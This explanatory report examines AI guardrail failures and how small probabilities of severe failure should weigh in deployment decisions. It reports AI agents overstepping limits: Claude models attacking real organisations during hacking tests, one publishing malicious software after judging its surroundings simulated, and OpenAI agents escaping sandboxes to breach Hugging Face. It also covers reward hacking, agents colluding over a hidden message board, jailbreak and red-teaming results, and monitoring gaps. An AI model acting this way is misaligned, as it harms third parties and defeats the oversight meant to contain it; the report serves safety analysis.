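# AI guardrail failures and how small probabilities of severe failure should count in deployment decisions

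## What guardrails are and what counts as a failure

An AI guardrail, also called a safeguard or mitigation, is any measure a developer or operator uses to try to keep an AI system's behaviour, or the effects of that behaviour, within set limits. This report covers general-purpose systems built on large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text to produce text and computer code. Many of these systems now work as agents that browse the web, run programs and carry out long tasks without a person watching each step. The knowledge that lets such a system help a vaccine researcher could also help someone plan an attack, and an agent with access to real computers can do damage even without an attacker.

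No guardrail works every time. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), states that developers cannot yet guarantee correct behaviour in every case. A developer who releases a model therefore accepts some residual risk, the risk that remains after the safeguards are in place. Usually the possible harm is small. The hard cases are severe failures, which may be very unlikely but would lead to mass casualties, very large economic loss or a lasting loss of human control.

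### The guardrails a request meets

Developers can put some protection in place before anyone uses a model by filtering hazardous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. But the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, points out that much of this material is also useful in medicine and computer defence, and that a model can sometimes work out the missing knowledge by combining harmless pieces. Other guardrails act when somebody uses the model, in roughly the following order.

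The first guardrails are access limits, which determine which version of a model a person gets based on who they are and what they want to use it for. A developer may release a new model to a small, closely monitored group before releasing it to the public. Verified researchers sometimes get a version that refuses fewer requests, so the vetting has to prevent much of the misuse that refusals would otherwise have prevented.

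The next guardrail is the model's own training, which teaches it to respond to a conversation with a refusal where the developer's policy calls for one. Developers train the model on examples of good answers and good refusals, then reward the answers that human or AI raters prefer. According to the Frontier Model Forum, this changes the model's surface behaviour but not its underlying ability. Further training on harmful examples, sometimes only dozens, can undo the refusal training.

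Filters are separate programs around the model. Most are classifiers, often language models themselves, that read the request, the answer or both and score how likely the text is to break the rules. If the score is above a set threshold, the system blocks the answer, ends the session or passes the case to a human reviewer. Some filters instead read the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. A stricter threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more legitimate ones, such as nurses' questions about overdoses, so how often a filter misses harmful requests depends partly on the threshold the developer chooses.

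For agents, what the system does matters as much as what it writes. A permission system checks a proposed action, such as running a piece of code or opening a database, and allows it, refuses it or asks a human. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that restricts which network connections and files the agent can reach, so that a bad action stays inside. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that a sandbox works even when the other safeguards have failed, but that an agent cut off from the outside world cannot do some of the jobs people want it to do.

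The last guardrail is monitoring. A monitor reads the record of what the system is doing, often including its chain of thought, the text a model writes before it answers or acts. Taylor and colleagues note that the monitor is now commonly another language model. An alarm can block the next action, call a human or lead the operator to shut the system down. Monitoring is more useful when it is fast, because a review a week later may prevent the next failure but comes too late to stop the one it finds. Human reviewers are slow, and Bengio and colleagues add that they are prone to automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily.

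### Three ways to fail

A guardrail failure occurs when a system does something a guardrail was meant to prevent. The user, the model or the operator can cause it.

A user can defeat a guardrail with a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to produce what its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works across most prohibited requests in a domain, such as biology. Testers at the AI Security Institute (AISI) found a way past the safeguards of every system they tried, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

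A model can also take an out-of-scope action, which means acting outside its task or permissions when no user has asked it to. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes models under test that got around the controls isolating them from the internet and took "dangerous actions that no human directed".

A guardrail can also fail because the operator leaves it off or sets it up wrongly. For example, a working filter never runs, or a sandbox has an open connection to the outside. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic traced intrusions by its Claude models into other organisations' systems to a test environment that everyone involved believed was offline.

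Some failures are hard to classify by cause. Anthropic at first judged its incidents to be closer to an operational failure than a model failure. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it named both a failure of operational security and two faults in the models' behaviour. The second account seems better, because the open connection explains how the models could reach real systems but not why one of them carried on after recognising that the systems were real. Any tally of failures by cause will involve judgements like this, so two careful people could produce different tallies from the same records.

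Containment was the guardrail that failed in those tests. Anthropic had deliberately switched off the filters and monitoring that accompany its released models, to measure what the bare models could do. A failure rate from such tests therefore cannot be used as the failure rate of the finished product, whose safeguards, Anthropic maintains, would have blocked the behaviour.

Blocking a legitimate request is also an error, but the term "guardrail failure" does not cover it. This over-refusal is a drawback of guardrails and explains why developers do not set every threshold to its strictest level.

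### Failure and harm

A guardrail can fail without causing harm. In July 2026, models under test at AISI took unsanctioned actions against real people who had nothing to do with the test. AISI (2026) found no real-world harm but still treated the incident as serious. In another case, an accidental misconfiguration had made a test impossible to solve. The model tried to cheat by running code on an outside service, which set off a security alert. AISI reports that no damage was done and no information leaked.

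A count of only harmful events would be zero for both, and would not show how often the limit fails. The difference between a near miss and a disaster may be an alert that happened to work or a target that happened to be well defended. Bengio and colleagues define a hazard as an event with the potential to cause harm, and risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. By these definitions, a guardrail failure is a hazard. Calculating the risk requires knowing the failure rate, how often a failure leads to harm, and how severe the harm is.

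The severity of a failure depends heavily on things outside the model. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, identify three. The deployment context is what people use the system for and the environment it runs in. Affordances are the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world, such as a web browser or a payment account. Permissions are its authorisations to use them. Suppose an agent deletes files it should have kept. In a sandbox that the operator rebuilds every night, the error wastes a few minutes. If the same agent has administrator rights over the computers that run a power grid, the error could cut off a city's electricity, and other systems that depend on the grid may fail in turn. The model and its error rate are the same in both cases. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) gives the general rule that the more access an agent has, or the higher the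 stakes, the greater the potential harm when it errs or exceeds its instructions.

A jailbroken model that only writes text has few permissions to abuse, so the severity of the failure depends mostly on the subject of its answer and what the recipient can do with it.

Stix and colleagues also grade loss-of-control events by severity (how many people are affected and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and can be contained only with difficulty, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control, such as human extinction, is permanent and maximally severe. The boundaries are best treated as aids to intuition, as Stix and colleagues intend. Both AISI events would fall at the very bottom of this scale.

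### Why a limit on a learned system is not a barrier

The word "guardrail" comes from roads and bridges, and it is misleading when applied to AI. Engineers crash-test a steel barrier with a vehicle of known weight, at a known speed and angle, to learn roughly how much load barriers of that design will take. Drivers also don't search the barrier for weak spots the way some people search AI guardrails.

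Little of this applies to a trained refusal, which has no rated strength. Training adjusts a vast set of numbers until the model declines the examples in front of it, and the developer has to hope that the refusals extend to requests nobody thought of. Bengio and colleagues stress that even a model trained with flawless feedback can fail in situations unlike those it has seen. It may answer one request and refuse another that means the same to a person. Because most systems choose their words partly at random, a model may also answer a request on one try and refuse it on the next. People do look for weak spots, and every copy of a released model has the same ones.

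A sandbox is closer to the steel barrier because an engineer can list the connections it permits. But it too is software and may contain flaws its makers don't know about, and a capable agent inside it may find them, as OpenAI's agent did.

Testing cannot prove that a model never fails. If a model fails on one query in a million, a tester who sends it 10,000 independent queries has a 99% chance of seeing no failures. A model that never fails would also show none, so the tester could not tell the two apart. A longer test without failures would rule out lower failure rates, but some rate above zero would always remain possible.

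Many tests do not resemble real use. General-purpose systems operate in what Bengio and colleagues call open-ended domains, where there are too many possible situations for developers to foresee, let alone try out. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's own figure that in 43% of audit transcripts for its model Claude Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal state linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made. According to cheema, Anthropic says almost nothing about the direction or size of the effect. The complaint is fair, because without that information a reader cannot know whether the audits make the model look better than it is.

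Researchers are working on mathematical proofs that a model meets a given safety condition. The existing methods assume that a model will be used under the same conditions in which it was tested, and they do not yet scale to large models.

### Units of probability

A nonzero probability of failure needs a unit, because the same guardrail can look very reliable in one unit and poor in another. A rate per query describes one request and its answer. A rate per run describes one attempt by an agent at a task, which may take hundreds of steps. A probability per release covers the whole time a model is in use, and a probability per year covers all models and users over twelve months.

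The conversion is short. Let *p* be the chance that a single query ends in failure. The chance that it does not is 1 − *p*. If the queries are independent, the chance that *n* of them all pass without failure is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

At an average of one failure per million queries, the chance of at least one failure is 0.1% over a thousand queries, about 9.5% over a hundred thousand, 63% over a million, and 95% over three million. The chance over a million queries is less than 100% because one failure per million is only an average. Some batches of a million contain two or three failures, and more than a third contain none.

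The formula also applies to the steps within a run. An agent that errs on one step in 10,000 and takes 500 steps has about a 5% chance of erring at least once, if the steps are independent. The formula can also be used to turn a yearly target into a failure rate per query. A developer who serves a billion queries a year and wants no more than a 1% chance of a single severe failure needs a severe-failure rate of about one in a hundred billion. The overall failure rate can be higher than that, because only some failures are severe. If one query in a million fails and one failure in 10,000 is severe, the severe-failure rate is one in ten billion, which still leaves about a 9.5% chance of at least one severe failure over a billion queries.

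Independence between failures is a strong assumption. An average of one failure per million queries could mean that every query has the same small chance of failing, or that there is one chance in a thousand that the release contains a flaw which makes one query in a thousand fail. A developer cannot tell which from the average alone. Over a million queries, the expected number of failures is one in both cases. In the first, the chance of seeing any failure is 63%. In the second, it is about 0.1%, but if the flaw is there, it causes about a thousand failures.

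A failure rate also means little unless the reader knows the denominator. Anthropic's first search of its test records found six runs with intrusions among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, and four of the six had hit the same organisation. By the time it published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic had found one more incident, bringing the total to four, and had widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, many of them from work unrelated to hacking. That gives a rate of one incident in 120 million transcripts. Both rates are correct, but only the first is much help in estimating the risk of running another cybersecurity test.

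Suppose a developer estimates that a model ready for release has a one in ten thousand chance of a severe failure over the whole life of the release. The failure will very probably never happen, and if the developer holds the model back, people who would have used it lose its benefits. But releasing it exposes many people to a risk they never agreed to, and the next release will add another. How should such a small probability count in the developer's decision?

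## How often people get round the safeguards on released models

Any estimate of that one-in-ten-thousand chance has to start from how often guardrails fail. Jailbreaks are the best-studied failures because it is easy to pay people to attempt them. Developers and governments use red teams, testers who look for a system's weaknesses by attacking it with permission. The results come in three main forms: the share of attempts that succeed, the hours experts need to find a universal jailbreak, and the share of harmless requests the system wrongly refuses.

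### How each measure can mislead

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems and runs public jailbreaking contests, publishes success rates per attempt in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Attempts to get help from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, succeed 1.4% of the time for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released the same month, the rates are 5.7% and 6.2%.

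Repeating an attempt takes almost no effort, so even a 1.4% success rate matters. If attempts are independent, 50 give an even chance of at least one success, and 200 give a 94% chance. Red teams do work at this scale. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how testers at AISI sent thousands of automated prompts to a system that had first declined to explain how to make a lethal mixture, and eventually got the recipe.

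Real attempts are not independent, though, and Gray Swan's contest figures give some idea of how far off the assumption of independence may be. In its contest of November 2026, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% against the most resistant model to 11.4% against the least. The totals listed with that contest are 4,508 participants and 5.7 million messages, of which 2.8% broke through. If every message had an independent 2.8% chance of success, anyone who sent a hundred would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. Participants sent more than 1,200 messages each on average, yet only about a quarter of them ever succeeded. Either most of the others gave up within a few dozen messages or success depends heavily on who is trying, and probably both are true. To the extent that skill matters, the average rate overstates the danger from unskilled attackers and understates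 the danger from skilled ones.

Expert hours are a more useful measure for defenders, since they show how much work an attacker has to do. But only the first attacker has to do that work, because anyone who learns of a universal jailbreak can then use it in minutes. The Star's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026) reports that some methods circulate widely online, while some people who find one keep it secret so that developers cannot fix the flaw. The number of hours also depends on the testers. Inside knowledge of the filters reduces it, and poor tools increase it.

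The refusal rate shows how much the safeguards hinder legitimate users. A system that refused everything would be perfect on the other two measures, which is why *FORTRESS* (2025), a benchmark of safeguards against misuse relevant to national security, says an ideal safeguard should restrict adversarial users without making the model less useful. An average refusal rate can hide a much higher rate within a small group. If a filter blocked one conversation in 2,000, and nearly all the blocked ones came from toxicologists and chemistry teachers, the average user would notice nothing even though toxicologists would find the product useless.

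### Anthropic's filters and the people paid to beat them

The best-documented defence is a pair of filters that Anthropic put around its Claude models. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted content, such as lists of common medications, and forbidden content, such as how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model then wrote many example requests and answers for each category, and the researchers trained two classifiers on them. One reads the request, and the other reads the answer as the model produces it and can cut it off partway.

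Sharma and colleagues invited 405 of 800 applicants to test a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. Participants were given ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten. An answer counted if it was rated at least half as detailed as answers from a model without safeguards. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and sent in 113 reports. No report had answers to all ten questions, but nine had answers to more than six. When the researchers required the full detail of an unguarded model, no report had answers to more than five.

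This result is strong, but the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service. A filter that blocks nearly half of all traffic will also block many jailbreaks, and no developer could sell it.

One report at first appeared to describe a universal jailbreak, but the classifier had worked. A programming error had let up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) reach the user after the classifier flagged the answer. The failure was the operator's rather than the classifier's, but it would be just as useful to an attacker.

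The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) objected to the target, arguing that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still expose a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues partly answer this by explaining that they are mainly worried about novices, who need help with nearly every step of a long process and cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one. Their most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions, so they assume a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. If the steps were independent, someone who needed ten such answers would get them all about 0.6% of the time.

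That reply works for a novice, but a partial jailbreak may be as useful as a universal one to a trained chemist who is missing only one or two steps. However, many of the highest-scoring answers seem to have been less useful than their scores implied, because participants had learned to score well under the grading method without extracting much dangerous detail.

Sharma and colleagues then built a usable version, with smaller classifiers and a constitution about chemical weapons. They tested it automatically on a large set of synthetic jailbreak attempts, of which 86% succeeded against refusal training alone and under 5% succeeded with the classifiers. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, though the effect was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. Running the classifiers increased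 the computing needed by 23.7%.

The 86% is the success rate for the prompts in the automated test, not the rate at which people jailbreak an unfiltered Claude. When the researchers ran a random sample of prompts from the human red-teaming on a slightly earlier version of the same model, also with refusal training alone, only about 14% succeeded. Adding both filters cut that to 0.5%. A success rate depends as much on the attacks as on the model, and the two sets of prompts differ a great deal. For the automated test, the researchers had discarded attempts that failed even against a model with no safeguards, while the human participants had often altered the questions so much that a success yielded little.

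In February 2025 Anthropic let the public try to get round its safeguards. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post with the same title as the paper, reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours and more than 300,000 chats on eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000.

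Anthropic gives two reasons why the demonstration was easier to break than a real product. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, when in normal operation it could have investigated suspicious accounts and fixed weaknesses. Both points are fair, but a week-long contest with a top prize of $20,000 is weak evidence of what an attacker with months and a large budget could do. Sharma and colleagues accept that stronger incentives might have produced stronger attacks.

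### The 2026 successor

Further testing found two kinds of weakness in the original pair of classifiers, so Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) redesigned the system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Their "exchange" classifier judges an answer together with the request that produced it, because text that looks harmless alone may not look harmless next to the request. This was more robust but used more compute. They then reduced the compute by running a lightweight check on every exchange and a heavier one only on the exchanges it flags. In the final version, the lightweight check reads the model's own activations and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the heavier one.

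The counts below cover "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got a model to answer more than five of eight target questions in half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Ordinary traffic refused | Extra computing (older pair = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of filters | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
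| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version and found no universal jailbreak. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. They had found four universal jailbreaks against the older pair, after an average of 27 hours each.

Cunningham and colleagues report a fortyfold reduction in computing relative to the compute-heavy exchange classifier. Relative to the older pair of classifiers, the reduction is about 29-fold, which is still large. Their comparison of refusal rates overstates the new design's benefit. They compare the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own rebuild of the older system refused only 0.073%, so much of the improvement came before the new design.

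The evidence for greater robustness is weaker, because one success is too few to give a reliable rate. At the older pair's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced between three and four high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. (The section on estimating rare failures covers how much a small count can prove.) The researchers also changed the questions and the payment scheme along the way. The new system is probably harder to break, but these counts alone don't establish it.

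Bounty hunters found no universal jailbreak of the two-stage version in 569,000 queries. A footnote in the paper reports that expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. So when a bounty programme finds nothing, a developer can conclude only that bounty hunters didn't find a universal jailbreak for the reward offered, not that none exists.

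Cunningham and colleagues also found that getting past a filter often makes the model's answers worse, which attack counts don't show. On a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2%. Under two attacks designed to get past the older filters, it scored 32.3% and 49%. An attacker who gets through may therefore get much worse advice than the model normally gives. But the gap between the two attack scores suggests that somebody could find an attack that weakens the model less.

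### What outside testers find

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found in May 2024 that widely used chatbots were highly vulnerable to even basic jailbreaks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* (2024). AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, reports that the expert effort needed for a jailbreak rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. According to the UK government's summary, the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours.

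A 40-fold increase on a few minutes is still less than a working day, and it applies only to the categories of request in which developers have invested most. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the leader of AISI's red team said some other kinds of request took more like ten minutes. The time also varied by developer. The team needed about half an hour for some of the latest models and about five hours for others.

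In 2026, AISI was still often getting round safeguards within hours. In May, The Star reported that its red team had needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. In July, OpenAI summarised AISI's tests in the system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, the technical report that accompanies the model's release. *U.K. agency finds 'universal jailbreaks'...* (Forlini and Kahn, 2026) reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks, including long ones that the model carried out as an agent, and often developed them within hours. OpenAI had given the testers access that ordinary users don't have, which probably saved them time. OpenAI then worked to reproduce and block those jailbreaks, but AISI expects further testing to find similar ones.

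Expert hours may also become a poorer measure of how hard safeguards are to get round. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When a computer does the searching, an attack depends less on human skill and more on money.

The research nonprofit FAR.AI already measures in dollars what it costs to find a jailbreak. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues ran the same attacks on four leading models in July 2026. They called an attack universal if it worked on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five domains. Of 1,000 attacks assembled at random from known components, 63 were universal against xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of 500 assembled by experts, 385 were universal against Grok and 231 against Gemini. No attack in either set was universal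 against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding a universal jailbreak by random search cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. FAR.AI estimates that the same method would cost more than $14,000 for each of the other two models, if it worked at all.

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol in the same month that OpenAI published AISI's successes against it. Both results can be right, because Timm and colleagues deliberately left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses and had no privileged access. Their test shows whether a developer has dealt with well-known attacks, while AISI's shows what a skilled and well-informed team can still do. A developer who quoted only FAR.AI's result would badly mislead people, and FAR.AI itself warns in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that a clean result is "not a certificate of safety".

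The same post argues that attackers refused by one model will try others, so the group's safety depends heavily on the model with the weakest safeguards. This seems right for attackers who need only general competence, and $58 is the relevant figure for them. If an attacker needs the abilities of the best model, that model's defences matter more.

A month before FAR.AI's test, researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 within days of its release on 9 June, according to Forlini and Kahn. The jailbreak unlocked hacking abilities that Anthropic had meant to keep from ordinary users. The US government responded on 12 June by imposing export controls on Fable 5 and the model underlying it. Anthropic had no way to verify its users' nationalities, so it had to disable both models for everyone.

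### Paying for jailbreaks, and fixing them

Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for each flaw they report, have become a normal way to test safeguards. Gray Swan has paid out more than $1 million since September 2024, and *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports another $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking models from leading companies. Researchers who find jailbreaks outside such contests are worse off. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) says that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them.

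Stanislav Fort, of the security company AISLE, told Fortune that patching what AISI had found in GPT-5.6 would stop those specific attacks but not others of the same kind. Developers also leave some gaps open to avoid refusing legitimate requests. The Star describes a loophole in Claude, found by the security firm LayerX, that would let a malicious user attack a computer network. Closing it could also stop companies from testing their own defences with Claude, and it was still open weeks after LayerX had told Anthropic about it.

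### Misuse in actual use

Outsiders learn what people actually do with released models mostly from what developers detect and decide to publish, because red teams show only what is possible. Anthropic, for example, found through its monitoring that hackers backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into roughly 30 companies and government agencies. Timm and colleagues also cite cases in which lone attackers used AI models to plan shootings and bombings.

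Counts of such cases are a lower limit on misuse. Companies have to find a few bad users in an enormous volume of activity, and The Star notes that they are wary of banning legitimate customers, so doubtful cases tend to go unpunished. A jailbreak that makes a request look innocent to a filter may also make it look innocent to a monitor. Developers also can't see what happens on other companies' models. The counts leave out the total number of attempts, so they can't be turned into a failure rate. The group behind a campaign against thirty targets could be the only one to succeed among ten that tried or among ten thousand, and the safeguards' failure rate would be very different in each case.

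Misuse of downloadable models is even harder to count. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can run it on their own computer. It then runs without the developer's filters, account checks and monitoring, though the user can install similar ones. Only the trained refusals remain, and the user can remove those too. Noam Schwartz, who heads the AI security company Alice, told the New York Times that removing them was very complicated a year earlier and that "now you can just do it from your phone".

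This limits what safeguards on closed models can achieve. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones in late 2025. If that gap persists, even a perfect filter on a closed model would keep a dangerous ability from determined users for less than a year, unless the developers of open models also withheld it. That delay may still help vaccine makers or people patching software, for example.

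### How far the figures go

There is good evidence that safeguards have made misuse harder, at least for the domains and developers with the most investment in them. The 40-fold rise in AISI's figures and the gap between $58 and $14,000 in FAR.AI's both support this, and neither organisation has a product to defend. There is equally good evidence that skilled evaluators keep getting past the safeguards. AISI found universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 before its release in July 2026, and OpenAI said at the launch that people would discover new ones.

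Getting from there to a probability of severe failure is much harder. A developer would need to know how many people are trying to get round the safeguards, how skilled they are and what they could do with the answers, and red teams measure none of this. There is no settled method even for comparing two safeguards. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, finds no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work, or how much stronger they should become as models grow more capable.

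## How often models exceed their limits unprompted

A model can take out-of-scope actions without anyone trying to get it past its limits. These actions are harder to count than jailbreaks, because a red team can decide how many attacks to try, while a developer has to search the records of ordinary runs for behaviour that nobody expected. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each found serious cases in their own hacking tests and published long accounts of them.

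### Anthropic's capture-the-flag exercises

Anthropic's incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, a common way to measure hacking ability. The model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Anthropic told Claude in its prompts that it had no internet access, but did not list the systems it was allowed to attack. The misconfiguration described earlier left the internet connection open, and in six of 141,006 runs Claude got into real organisations' systems. A seventh such run was found later. The incidents were prolonged, with Anthropic estimating roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work in each run.

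The first six runs came from three models, which responded differently from one another to signs that the targets were real. Four were by Claude Opus 4.7, all in the same exercise, where the fictional target company shared its name with a real one. When the model had trouble reaching the fictional target, it found the real company on the internet and attacked that. In all four runs it wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. It collected credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. Its mistake was mostly about permission, because it assumed that anything it could reach was part of the exercise and almost never checked. When Anthropic reran parts of these transcripts with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

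Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly claimed that it was in a simulation, and it published a malicious software package in a public registry from which programmers around the world install code. According to Anthropic, the package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems. Early in the run, the model had written in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It later concluded that everything around it was simulated, partly because the systems' clocks gave the year as 2026, although that was the correct year.

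Anthropic tested how much this stated belief mattered by restarting the model partway through the run and editing the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was conclusive. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence one piece at a time, without the history of the run, were much more likely to interpret it as coming from real systems. So the evidence was good enough to recognize the systems as real, but the model had interpreted it in the way that let the task continue.

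The third model, an internal research model, scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real and had no connection to the exercise. In July Anthropic found this cautiously encouraging because the research model was the newest of the three. But when researchers later reran it from points in the same transcript, it kept attacking in most runs, so the original stop may have been luck.

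The affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed anything. The seventh run, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, dates from January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August because its first search had missed a set of transcripts. The delay matters because a common argument for a model's safety is that it has no known incidents, and the strength of that argument depends on how thoroughly people have searched for them. In March 2026 METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 was very low. METR added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. By then an early version of the model had broken into third parties' systems during a test, and nobody knew. METR's observation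 was still correct, because it concerned public use.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Anthropic's models used a connection that people had left open by mistake, but OpenAI's models found their own way onto the internet. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that models under test had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks that each require a working attack on a piece of software through one specified flaw. The agents' sandboxes had no direct internet connection, only access to an internal service for installing software. The agents found previously unknown flaws in that service and exploited them to reach the internet.

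In its technical report, OpenAI says that agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers between 11 and 13 July and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents also used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on other services. OpenAI's customer data was unaffected. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and published a notice about it four days before OpenAI worked out that its models were responsible.

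OpenAI then let two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine the records at its offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a shared place to leave messages and sent more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which anyone can use.

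If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than 6% of the agents ever used the message board. But when the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them took part. An average over all the agents would not show this difference.

People at OpenAI had several chances to stop the activity earlier. Agents first left notes for one another during training in May, and late that month an internal team saw some of this and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using an improvised message board, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue. A week later the agents' activity crashed the software service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which incidentally erased the message board, and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents had a new board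 the next day. If monitoring failures were estimated only from missed detections, the 27 June alert would count as a success, even though the run continued.

### Why the agents did it

OpenAI names four patterns behind the agents' behaviour: cheating, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and a tendency to adopt goals from other agents.

The cheating is known as reward hacking. In reinforcement learning, a developer scores a model's attempts at a task and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely, so training reinforces any shortcut that scores well. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post on a practice website with a particular time on it, but the website had no way to set the time. The agent gave itself administrator rights over its machine, used them to change the time, and received a reward. OpenAI reviewed its records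 and found that such probing, and cheating more generally, had become more common as training went on. The company says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, but it found these only after the incident.

The agents' persistence made the cheating worse. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Many of the unsolved tasks probably have no solution. METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be attacked through the specified flaw. Agents that were allowed more reasoning were also more likely to join the board. The first note in May came from an agent whose task depended on a file it could not get. OpenAI is now expanding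 the training that rewards agents for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping.

The communication probably arose from OpenAI's training, which deliberately teaches models to divide up work through an official messaging tool. OpenAI believes that agents generalised from this to improvised channels when the tool was switched off. During one training run, the more serious unauthorised messages, such as those sharing data with other agents, rose sharply, but the overall rate stayed roughly level, so tracking only the total would have missed the change.

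Communication also let agents persuade one another. One agent wrote that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused. Another posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first carried on as though it had permission. A few agents refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email the real owner of a dataset, but METR found that such objections rarely limited what agents did. One agent acknowledged in its reasoning that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them did so.

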